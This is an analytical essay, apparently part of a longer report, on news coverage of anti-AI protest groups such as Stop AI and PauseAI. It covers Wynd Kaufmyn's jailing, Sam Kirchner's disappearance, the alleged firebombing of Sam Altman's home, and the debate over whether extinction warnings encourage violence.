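Gazetteer SF sent a reporter to hear from the defence and covered Russell's testimony and the dismissed count. It also reported that Kaufmyn wore red sandals and that Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, once came to her "very special" divorce party. These details make her seem likeable and a little eccentric. The article on her sentencing calls the protest a blockade but doesn't mention the chain, and this omission makes the prosecution harder to understand.

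By August, coverage focused on a 69-year-old woman going to jail. Shugerman (2026), in *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI*, introduced her as she tailored a pair of jeans and bought doughnuts for her send-off. Several outlets called her a retired teacher. She had taught engineering and computer science at a college for four decades, so readers told only that she was a teacher may sympathise with her without realising that she has some technical knowledge.

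| Account | People quoted | Chain on the door | Offer of the sidewalk | Reason for the protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco District Attorney, June | Jenkins and the trial prosecutor | Yes | Yes | No |
| CBS News, June | Jenkins | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gazetteer SF, on the sentence | Kaufmyn and her lawyer | No | No | Yes |
| NDTV, August | Kaufmyn and her supporters | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the four accounts mentioned that the office was closed, although the closure matters for judging both the danger to the public and the disruption to OpenAI. The accounts are also less independent than the number of outlets suggests, because CBS News relied on the prosecutors and NDTV relied on the Guardian. Several articles may therefore contain only one reporter's work.

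Kaufmyn gave several reasons for protesting, and editors could choose which to quote. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* includes a recording of her from San Francisco County Jail. She first talked about AI systems that might take control and kill everyone, then about the war in Gaza, surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. The written introduction quotes her on surveillance, jobs and violence but not on extinction, so someone who read only the introduction would not learn of the belief on which she had based her defence.

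### The first person jailed for protesting AI?

Only Gazetteer SF came to Stop AI's press conference as the trial began, but Kaufmyn's jail term made news in several countries. Most of the headlines called her the first person jailed for protesting AI. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) made the claim without qualification, while IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) and Democracy Now! wrote that she was "believed to be" the first, and NDTV attributed the claim to her supporters.

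Taken literally, the claim is false. In December 2025 police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI's headquarters for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away. He was booked into San Francisco County Jail on a Thursday evening and was still there without bond the next day, more than eight months before Kaufmyn reported to the same jail system. But he was being held on an accusation. Kaufmyn had been convicted, and she may well be the first person sentenced to jail for a protest against AI companies.

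Even that depends on what counts as protesting AI. Wilkins (2026), in *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*, described people across the United States risking their freedom to oppose data centres. If their protests count, there are many more cases to check before anyone can call Kaufmyn the first. An arrest is not a sentence, though, and that also applies to the 13 students whom police arrested at OpenAI's Washington office four days before she surrendered. Gazetteer SF's narrower claim, that she was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, is much easier to defend.

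The words "for protesting AI" are also misleading. The police had offered to let Kaufmyn continue protesting nearby, and blocking the door for any other reason would have broken the same trespass law. In *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, Khan (2026) blurred the distinction between protesting and trespassing by condemning, on behalf of a human rights group, her imprisonment for "participating in a non-violent protest". A critic could reasonably call a week in jail too harsh for a peaceful sit-in, but should first acknowledge what the jury convicted her of.

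Krueger said that Kaufmyn could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". NDTV identified Krueger as an academic expert, but he also founded Evitable, a nonprofit that Stop AI's press coordinator described to Gazetteer SF as loosely affiliated with the group. The comparison is inexact because Parks broke the segregation rules she opposed, while Kaufmyn had no particular objection to the trespass law she broke. The court also fined Parks rather than sending her to jail.

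Little has been reported about other Stop AI cases. Stop AI announced that Kirchner and Reichstadter would go on trial on 6 January 2025 for three blockades in September and October 2024, and that they too would plead necessity, but it expected a postponement. If Kaufmyn was the first member to stand trial, neither man's case had reached a jury before that trial, and no outcome seems to have been reported since. An acquittal would not have made later blockades legal, since a jury's verdict does not bind other courts.

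### The blockade by Rawls's standards

The jury had to decide whether Kaufmyn broke the law and perhaps whether necessity excused it. John Rawls's account of civil disobedience concerns a separate question, whether a citizen in a reasonably just society may break the law at all. The blockade was public and apparently sincere. It is more debatable whether it was peaceful enough, because Jenkins argued that the protesters had endangered public safety.

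Her argument has some basis, because a chained exit can kill people in a fire and a closed office may still have guards or cleaners inside. But she didn't mention a fire risk or anyone in the building in her statement, and her argument would have been much stronger if the office had been open that day. Before he locked the door, Reichstadter said that OpenAI's work threatened everyone's life. That is a reason to tolerate some danger from the chain, but it doesn't show that the chain was safe.

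Rawls also thought that interfering with other people's liberties makes it harder to recognise an act as civil disobedience, which he saw as a way of addressing the majority. Kirchner told the crowd that he wanted to prevent OpenAI from building AGI, which sounds more like obstruction than persuasion. But the office was closed that Saturday, so the blockade could do little except send a message. The timing therefore strengthens Stop AI's case for calling the blockade civil disobedience under Rawls's account, but weakens the necessity defence, which requires an act that the defendant could reasonably think necessary to prevent the harm.

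Rawls also expects protesters to accept the legal consequences. Kaufmyn waited for the police, came to court, told Gazetteer SF that she would accept her punishment, and reported to jail on the scheduled day. Contesting the charges doesn't count against her, because a person can accept the consequences without agreeing with the prosecutor. Reichstadter openly announced that he would return to OpenAI, but defying a court order is harder to reconcile with respect for the law. Kirchner missed his hearing and then disappeared, so he does not meet this requirement.

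The conditions for justified disobedience are harder to meet. Rawls required a clear injustice, by which he chiefly meant a serious violation of equal basic liberties. A risk of extinction threatens everyone, including OpenAI's staff, so it is not an obvious case of one group denying another its rights. Stop AI's best answer is that a few companies are taking this risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. The danger has become easier to argue for since the blockade, though that does not make it an injustice. NDTV reported in August 2026 that more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies had signed a letter warning that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control it.

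Kaufmyn's plans after the verdict suggest that she had not exhausted normal political appeals. She told Gazetteer SF that Stop AI was turning from company executives to City Hall, because officials were "the ones that need to stop those companies", and that she hoped to win over Mandelman. Rawls would have wanted her to try City Hall before the blockade. But San Francisco's supervisors cannot ban AGI worldwide, and someone who expects extinction within three years may feel she has no time to work through every level of government. Rawls's exception for extreme cases might cover her, if she is right about the timing.

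Rawls's remaining condition concerns what would happen if every group with an equally good claim also broke the law. He feared that widespread disobedience would weaken respect for law and thought that such groups might need to coordinate. Students have since occupied the Washington lobby, and in November 2026 Stop AI members sat down in front of Anthropic's entrance after the company's stock market debut. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reported that police arrested four of them at the building owner's request, took them to a station and issued citations. A few peaceful sit-ins a year are far too few to weaken respect for law as Rawls feared, so this is the easiest of his conditions for Stop AI to meet.

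## How threats and attacks by individuals were linked to the groups

Most of the people arrested outside AI companies' offices had sat down and waited for the police. Since November 2025, reporters have also covered two much more alarming cases. A cofounder of Stop AI disappeared amid reports that he had threatened OpenAI's staff, and five months later a young man from Texas allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. The cofounder had spent almost two years organising protests, while the Texan had posted on two groups' internet forums. Some later coverage conflated the two cases.

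### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

According to The Atlantic, Stop AI's organisers met on Sunday 16 November 2025 to plan a demonstration, and Kirchner walked out after an argument about the wording of its message. That evening he allegedly asked Matthew Hall, the group's new leader, for access to its money and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Hall showed the magazine his emergency room discharge form. According to Hall, Kirchner apologised the next day but also said that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". The Atlantic could not reach Kirchner, so this account comes entirely from his former colleagues.

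That Monday, members of Stop AI called the police because they were worried about what Kirchner might do, but the call led to no action. They stayed in contact with him until Thursday evening. Shortly before 4 a.m. on Friday 21 November, he posted on X that he no longer belonged to Stop AI. His colleagues then found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. They alerted the police again and also warned the security teams of the big AI companies.

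WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reported that just before 11 a.m. someone called 911 about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay. A police radio recording includes the suspect's name and an allegation that he may have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites. OpenAI told its staff to stay indoors and sent them three pictures of him. It advised them to take off their badges when they left and not to wear the company's logo. Later that day, a senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity".

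It is still unclear whether Kirchner made a threat and, if so, what it was. Goldman reported that callers told the police he planned to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". Stop AI said in its statement that Hall feared Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against AI companies' employees, but that the group was "unaware of any specific threat". The Atlantic attributed the 911 calls to Kirchner's own associates, which makes it harder to explain why the two accounts differ. Perhaps one caller had heard something that the group's leaders had not, or described a vague fear in stronger terms to get a response. Nobody seems to have published a threat in Kirchner's own words. Several people remember him giving up on nonviolence, which is alarming but doesn't show that he planned to kill anyone.

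When Gazetteer SF asked about Kirchner at Wynd Kaufmyn's press conference in June 2026, she turned to the livestream camera and begged him to get in touch. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer* ("Resistance to AI is growing"), a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026, says he was still missing. No outlet seems to have reported a sighting since, or any criminal charge over the alleged threat or assault.

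### "Missing" and "on the run"

WIRED withheld Kirchner's name and called him someone "previously associated" with Stop AI. OpenAI's message to its staff had described him as "from StopAI". Both descriptions were defensible because he had announced his departure only hours earlier, but OpenAI's wording would lead a reader to blame the group more.

Futurism's first report, *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, was more colourful. Wilkins called the suspect an "anti-AI diehard" and thought it "perhaps only a matter of time" before heated rhetoric reached the real world. He pointed out that Kirchner might not be the man who had made the threats. But he also used a phrase that reporters normally keep for bombings, writing that Stop AI had "claimed responsibility" for the subpoena served on Altman.

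About two weeks after the lockdown, The Atlantic reported that a missing man's friends were looking for him every day. He had taken his bicycle but left his phone and laptop, and two of the friends suspected that he had gone camping. Futurism then retold the magazine's story in *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*. Unlike "missing", "on the run" means that he was fleeing, which nobody knew. A man who leaves home without his phone may be hiding from the police, but he may also be ill, ashamed or dead.

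The rest of Futurism's headline also goes further than the article. Police had described Kirchner as armed and dangerous in an internal alert, as a precaution for officers who might meet him. The alert did not establish that he had a gun. Stop AI said it had not believed he had a weapon or the means to get one. Futurism reported much lower in the article that members of the group thought he was not a danger to the public and worried more about his health.

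Small changes in the order of events can have a similar effect. Gazetteer SF, which is generally sympathetic to Stop AI, wrote in June 2026 that Kirchner "vanished after" the police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI. In Stop AI's account, his colleagues found his home empty before that warning, which led them to raise the alarm. Gazetteer SF's version makes it sound as if he was fleeing the police, who were looking for him largely because his friends had asked them to.

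PauseAI was not involved in any of this, but the coverage still mentioned it. WIRED only listed it among groups that had demonstrated outside AI companies. Futurism called the Zizians, a cult implicated in several murders, a "more extreme example of an AI skeptic group", and began the next sentence on the subject with "Another is Pause AI". Read literally, this makes PauseAI more extreme than Stop AI and groups it with alleged murderers. This was probably careless editing, since the article later describes PauseAI's aims accurately.

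Both groups responded quickly. Stop AI disavowed Kirchner's actions "in the strongest possible terms" and said it had kept him from getting its money, told the police and expelled him. It then told him that its members cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he had not "crossed a line you can't come back from". The statement ended "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader on an effective altruism forum thought this slogan badly out of place on a day when hundreds of OpenAI employees were frightened, and wanted Stop AI to say that Kirchner could never work on AI issues again. Another replied that the remark about a "line" presumably meant only that he hadn't yet hurt anyone. The first reader was right about the slogan. The appeal to Kirchner is easier to defend, because a group that wants a frightened and possibly dangerous man to come home has good reason to tell him he still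 can.

PauseAI US condemned violence and threats of violence "categorically" and said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding. It also said that organisers check every sign at its protests and turn away any with words or images that could suggest violence, such as blood, and that one volunteer is assigned to keep the sidewalk clear.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On Friday 10 April 2026, at about 4 a.m., someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in the Russian Hill district of San Francisco. It landed on a metal gate and started a small fire. Less than an hour later, security guards stopped a man at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, after he allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair. The guards told investigators that he said he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Nobody was hurt at either place.

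Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from the Houston suburb of Spring. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), officers found him with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document whose first part was titled "Your Last Warning". In it, prosecutors say, he called for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and admitted trying to kill Altman. He allegedly emailed a version to his former college in Texas the same day.

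Moreno-Gama faces separate federal and state prosecutions. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. "Firearm" is misleading here because federal law uses the word for homemade bombs as well as guns. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* used the clearer term "destructive device". The state charges are heavier and include two counts of attempted murder, with Altman and a security guard at his home as the alleged victims. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas man charged with two counts of attempted murder* (2026) also listed arson of the gate, attempted arson of an occupied building and attempted criminal threats, among other charges.

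*Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) quotes his public defender, Diamond Ward, calling the attack "a property crime at best". He pleaded not guilty in the state case on 5 May, according to *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (Rodriguez, 2026).

Police have also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. He spent that night in Redding, in far northern California, and the authorities have not explained why. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and no report connects the woman with a protest group.

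The most recent news of the case comes from a hearing on 8 July, which ABC7 San Francisco covered in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that would qualify him for mental health diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment and may later dismiss the charges. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing, which tests whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August. No outlet seems to have reported its outcome, or a verdict or plea deal in either case, so everything prosecutors say about him remains an allegation.

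Reporters and officials sometimes stated the allegation against Moreno-Gama as fact. The U.S. Attorney's Office said in the opening sentence of its statement that he "threw a Molotov cocktail", and noted only near the end that the law presumes him innocent. The headline of The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) also presents his guilt as fact. The U.S. attorney, Craig Missakian, said that he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* left out this condition and reported that federal authorities were already "labeling" the attack domestic terrorism.

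### What connected each man to the groups

A news report can link a violent person to a protest group because the person founded it, belonged to it, or posted on its forum. It can also link someone who had no contact with the group but shares its belief that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, or only a more general fear of AI. Weaker links apply to more people. Stop AI has had two founders, but anyone with an internet connection can join PauseAI's forum, and millions of people are afraid of AI.

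| Link | Kirchner | Moreno-Gama |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Yes, of Stop AI | No |
| Member | Yes, until Stop AI expelled him | No, according to both groups |
| Forum user | Yes, on PauseAI's server before he founded Stop AI | Yes, on both groups' forums |
| Shared belief in likely extinction | Yes | Yes, according to the document that police say he carried |
| Shared fear of AI | Yes | Yes |

Kirchner had very close ties to Stop AI. He had helped choose its tactics and had spoken for it in public, so the group cannot dismiss him as an outsider. However, he allegedly made the threat after the group had turned against him, and its members warned the police. That makes it hard to attribute the threat to the group, just as few people would describe a threat as a company's if its founder made it after the board had dismissed him and called the police.

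PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that Moreno-Gama had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators judged one ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI also said that he held no role, attended no events and took part in no campaigns.

The messages that reporters have quoted are gloomy. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reported that the suspect used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" on the server, after the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator could easily have read this at the time as a call to join a march, though in hindsight it sounds like a warning. The *Dune* reference would not have stood out among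 people who discuss AI.

Four days after the attack, Stop AI said that Moreno-Gama had joined its public forum some months earlier, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm "yes", and he stopped posting. The question is more worrying than anything PauseAI reported, since it probably means he wanted to discuss violence. But he asked only about speaking, and neither group has suggested that it knew of a plan.

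Both accounts come from organisations that want to look as distant from him as possible. PauseAI volunteered an embarrassing fact, which makes its account more believable. After the attack, a moderator began to delete his messages, as PauseAI normally does when it bans someone, and colleagues intervened because investigators might need them. PauseAI would also have been foolish to invent the number of messages, since Discord and the police can check it.

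Court documents neither confirm nor contradict what the groups have said. Prosecutors named no protest group when they announced the federal and state charges. They wrote that Moreno-Gama's document asked others to join "his movement", which suggests that he did not think he was acting for PauseAI or Stop AI. The court documents do support the claim that he shared a belief with the groups, because he allegedly wrote about "our impending extinction". But if Ward is right about the psychosis, that belief may explain less of what he allegedly did than it seems to.

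He made his most openly violent known remark before the attack in an online exchange with the hosts of the podcast *The Last Invention*, not on either group's forum. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, by Duffy for CNN, reported that he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

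### How the attack drew in groups he had never joined

On the day of the attack, Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). The institute is PauseAI's largest funder. By 12 April, PauseAI had condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and wished Altman and his family safety and peace. Stop AI posted on 14 April that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements".

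According to Duffy, Stop AI also said it had removed both its founders in 2025 after they made "provocative statements regarding violence". The statement distanced the group from the founders, Kirchner and Reichstadter, as well as from Moreno-Gama, but it also gave reporters a reason to discuss the three men together. The break with Reichstadter was less clear to outsiders. He stood beside Kaufmyn at her press conference in June, and Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated with the group.

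After commentators online began to call Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist", PauseAI accused a handful of them of using the attack to make the whole AI safety movement look extremist. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman that she was flying to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack took place, and that when she landed she was asked about a man she didn't know. She said he had used PauseAI's global server, which is separate from the channels where PauseAI US organises, and that she felt "really smeared".

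Most of the early news reports that mentioned PauseAI included its side. The Decoder updated its article with the group's denial on 12 April. An Associated Press report the next day, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), included the 34 messages and the ambiguous one. Goldman and Duffy reported the denials of both groups. FOX 11 mentioned PauseAI's condemnation but not its statement that the accused man had no role in the group. It also wrote that he was active on the server "two years ago", roughly when he joined. Duffy reported that he was still posting in the weeks before the attack, so FOX 11's mistake made the link look weaker than it was.

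The headlines were less careful than the articles. Fortune published the Associated Press report under a headline that called Moreno-Gama "a 20-year-old AI doomer", a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. The label defines him by a belief that he shares with many AI researchers. OPB's headline for its Associated Press report, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), gives only the accusation and the charge. CNN's headline was that the attack "exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement". This places the violence inside the movement, although Duffy's first sentence is about mainstream groups distancing themselves from the violence.

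Goldman's article did the most to connect the attack with both groups. It was a guide to "the anti-AI groups facing questions" and covered Kirchner's disappearance alongside Moreno-Gama's arrest. She quoted the groups at length and reported that neither had counted Moreno-Gama as a member. Still, introducing two organisations because of a firebombing will leave some readers with the impression that they had something to do with it. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that some members were anxious about this. Some Silicon Valley figures had already accused AI's critics of inspiring the violence, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported.

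By the summer, reports on the court case by Maxwell and ABC7 San Francisco mentioned neither group, so they did not need to include a denial. Broader articles about opposition to AI still made the connection and sometimes left out the denial. *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* ("A leader of the AI resistance movement has disappeared and the activists are preparing for war") (Kahan, 2026) presented Kirchner's disappearance to Israeli readers as a sign that the movement might turn to violence. Kirchner had then been missing for almost eight months, and nobody had reported an attack by him in that time.

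Omni's headline also claims that activists are resorting to violence. The article spends a few sentences on Kirchner, the attack on Altman's home and a shooting in Indianapolis, without mentioning that Stop AI had expelled Kirchner or that both groups had condemned the attack. These cases are poor support for the headline. Kirchner was an activist, but the only violence he is accused of is the assault on Hall. Moreno-Gama allegedly attacked Altman's home and an office, but no one has found evidence that he attended a protest. The Indianapolis gunman is unidentified and may not be an activist.

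### The shootings in Indianapolis and near Altman's home

In the same week as the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the house of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson in the middle of the night and left a note that read "no data centers". Gibson had supported a developer's request to rezone land for a data center. The gunman was still unknown in July.

The note is good evidence of a grievance about data centres, but local opposition to them usually has little to do with extinction. An AI safety advocate who had phoned AI companies to warn them about Kirchner wrote in *You can't trust violence* that it was unclear whether AI was a motive at all. At most, the gunman shared a general fear of AI with the protest groups. Yet Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* cited the shooting as an example of "violent AI opposition", and Duffy included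 it among attacks by the movement's fringe.

Even less is known about the gunfire near Altman's home early on Sunday 12 April, two days after the firebombing. The Advocate, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported that someone fired a single shot from a moving vehicle outside the house. Police recovered several guns and arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, which means firing a gun recklessly, whether or not the shooter meant to hit anyone or anything.

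News outlets were much more certain about what had happened. In a video caption, Global News (2026) said Altman's home had been the target of a "2nd attack in 2 days". In *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*, Barr (2026) wrote for ABC News that gunfire had struck the house, while Axios said only that someone appeared to have fired towards it. No published account establishes whether the two people knew who lived there, were aiming at the house, or had any opinion about AI. Axios nevertheless called the shooting a second attack, while reporting in the same article that there was "no clear trend of AI-related violence to date".

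## Whether warnings of human extinction encourage violence

Sam Kirchner believed that AI would soon kill everyone, and Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote much the same in a document police found on him. After each case, commentators blamed the people who spread this belief, including protest groups that forbid violence.

### The charge

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has argued most forcefully that warnings of human extinction encourage violence. In December 2024, almost a year before OpenAI locked down its offices, she asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was creating "the next Unabomber", a reference to Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against industrial society.

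She argued in *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, published in Techdirt after Kirchner's disappearance, that talk of imminent doom creates conditions in which vulnerable people can become dangerous, because almost any sacrifice looks small beside extinction. Much of her evidence consisted of statements by Stop AI's founders. On a podcast in October 2024, Kirchner said that a criminal record doesn't matter to people who will soon be dead, and that he was willing to die for the cause. A month earlier, Guido Reichstadter had written that if AGI developers were treated in proportion to the danger they posed, many "would have a bullet put through their head".

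After the attack on Sam Altman's home, Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. She named Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who she said never advocates violence but keeps "raising the stakes about doom". The international group's language can be just as alarming. PauseAI's *Into the endgame*, written by the group's leader, said that the worst threats the group had predicted were already here and that a point of no return was approaching.

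Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was vaguer about whom he blamed. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him calling some of the conversation about AI "not necessarily responsible" and warning that such ideas "do have consequences". He criticised both "doomers", for their dark view of humanity, and people who promise that AI will give everyone a beachside home. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, more bluntly called the attack "the logical outcome" of Yudkowsky's book.

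In *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, the partisan newsletter The Dossier challenges people who expect extinction to name a moral theory that would allow them to stop at op-eds and speeches. It argues that if greater harms justify more extreme responses, and extinction is the greatest harm, then anyone who takes even a modest chance of extinction seriously should accept extreme measures once petitions fail.

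This argument holds only if violence would make extinction less likely. If someone killed a chief executive, his company and its rivals would keep building the same systems, and the killing would probably discredit everyone who wants them to stop. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that nothing hurts the cause more, and that violence would be immoral even if it worked. So a person can believe the warning and consistently reject violence. Weiss-Blatt's charge could still be right, because she is predicting what some frightened people will do, and they may not reason this carefully.

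### The replies

Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI thinks protest groups make violence less likely. She told Goldman that nonviolent organising mattered even more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Elmore made a more modest defence, describing her work as "democratic change through democratic means" and saying that her group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message.

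Sizemore's argument is plausible, but Kirchner's case doesn't fit it well. He had more nonviolent work to do than almost anyone in the movement, and he allegedly gave up on nonviolence anyway. Moreno-Gama's case fits better, since PauseAI says he never came to an event, but perhaps peaceful protest would never have satisfied him.

Mauro Lubrano, an extremism researcher, distinguishes violent opponents of technology from people who want regulation or a pause. He told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the peaceful groups, but he also thinks that ignoring them is dangerous. He says the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early 19th century, opposed the way new machinery disrupted their lives and turned to violence after nobody listened.

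Lubrano is right about the groups, but his distinction only partly answers Weiss-Blatt. She accepts that Elmore is peaceful but argues that a peaceful speaker can still lead a listener to violence. Sorting organisations by their aims cannot show whether she is right.

Yudkowsky's best-known statement about force appeared in *Time* magazine in 2023, when he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban. After the attack on Altman's home, the engineer John Alioto argued in a debate that this was violent rhetoric and had helped create the conditions for the attack. His host, Shapira, replied in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* that any strictly enforced treaty rests on force as a last resort, and that this has nothing to do with lawless attacks by individuals. Shapira's reading of the article is better, because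 a proposal for what states should do under a treaty is not permission for a private person to throw a firebomb. However, a careless or disturbed reader might remember only the airstrike.

Other critics point out that AI executives gave the same warnings. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon" a year earlier. Employees' warnings can be starker. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who claimed on resigning from Anthropic that senior people in the industry soften their language for the press but express the same fear in private.

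Some evidence suggests that an executive's words reached the accused man. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama's document cites a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that extremely capable systems could arrive as early as 2026, and refers to Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These citations make it hard to blame protest groups alone, but they don't show that the warnings are harmless. If extinction talk encourages violence, it presumably does so whoever is talking. A chief executive may even be more persuasive than an activist, because he has no obvious reason to frighten people about his own product.

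Several researchers place more blame on the industry's confident message that AI is coming whether people want it or not than on its fears of extinction. Combs (2026) reported in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create desperation. In *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, the extremism researcher Jordyn Abrams (2026) draws on the work of Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, who traces violence over AI to three sources of grievance, none of which depends on a fear of extinction: changes in the economy, in the power of states and institutions, and in personal and social life. He also traces it to an "accountability gap" over who is responsible for these changes.

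### From hearing a warning to planning an attack

For a warning to lead to an attack in the way critics fear, someone must hear it, believe it, lose hope of stopping AI lawfully and then decide to hurt somebody. Psychologists have often described radicalisation as a sequence like this. In Fathali Moghaddam's "staircase to terrorism" (2005), people climb from a sense of injustice towards an attack, with fewer reaching each higher floor. Lygre and colleagues reviewed the research on the staircase in 2011 and found support for many of its psychological processes, but none for the transitions between floors. People may skip steps or take them in another order. For instance, someone already drawn to violence may then look for a cause.

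Having heard warnings of human extinction does little to predict who will become violent, because so many people have heard them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a drive to spread them through sponsored posts and popular YouTubers, including an eight-week fellowship whose members had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. A documentary about Stop AI, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, had about 60,000 views before its maker removed it, according to Techdirt. A year after its release, Moreno-Gama wrote on PauseAI's server that "we are close to midnight". The similar wording is weak evidence that the film influenced him, because campaigners have used midnight as an image of catastrophe since the Doomsday Clock of 1947.

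Fewer people believe the warnings than hear them. Reletter's *AI PANIC* lists an issue of Weiss-Blatt's newsletter that reports a study and, according to its headline, doomsday warnings neither concern nor mobilise the public. This seems slightly at odds with her claim that the warnings radicalise people. They could both be true, since a warning that bores almost everyone may still obsess a rare individual, and a survey of the public would reveal little about such a person.

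Sincere belief in a coming catastrophe seldom leads to violence. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that expecting an apocalypse makes people tolerate more risk and accept more extreme acts, and she cites the Islamic State's use of end-times prophecy. But she also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is around 100 million adults, almost none of whom have attacked anyone. Jehovah's Witnesses have expected the end for well over a century, and they refuse military service.

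The comparison with religion is limited because someone who thinks OpenAI will end the world knows where to find the company and may think there is still time to prevent this, while a believer who thinks God will end it has nobody to stop. In this way, the fear of AI resembles the belief that abortion is murder, which also identifies particular people as killers. A few opponents of abortion have murdered doctors, while millions who share their belief have only voted, prayed or marched.

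The research gives more support to the claim that despair encourages violence. Nicole Tausch and colleagues (2011) studied German students opposed to tuition fees, Muslims in India and Muslims in Britain. People who thought that ordinary political action could work were more willing to take part in it and less inclined to support violent or otherwise unacceptable tactics. Contempt for opponents was associated with greater support for such tactics, while anger was associated mainly with ordinary protest. The studies surveyed attitudes and intentions, so they cannot show that despair leads anyone to commit violence. They do suggest that warnings are safer when they offer people something useful to do than when they stress how little time is left.

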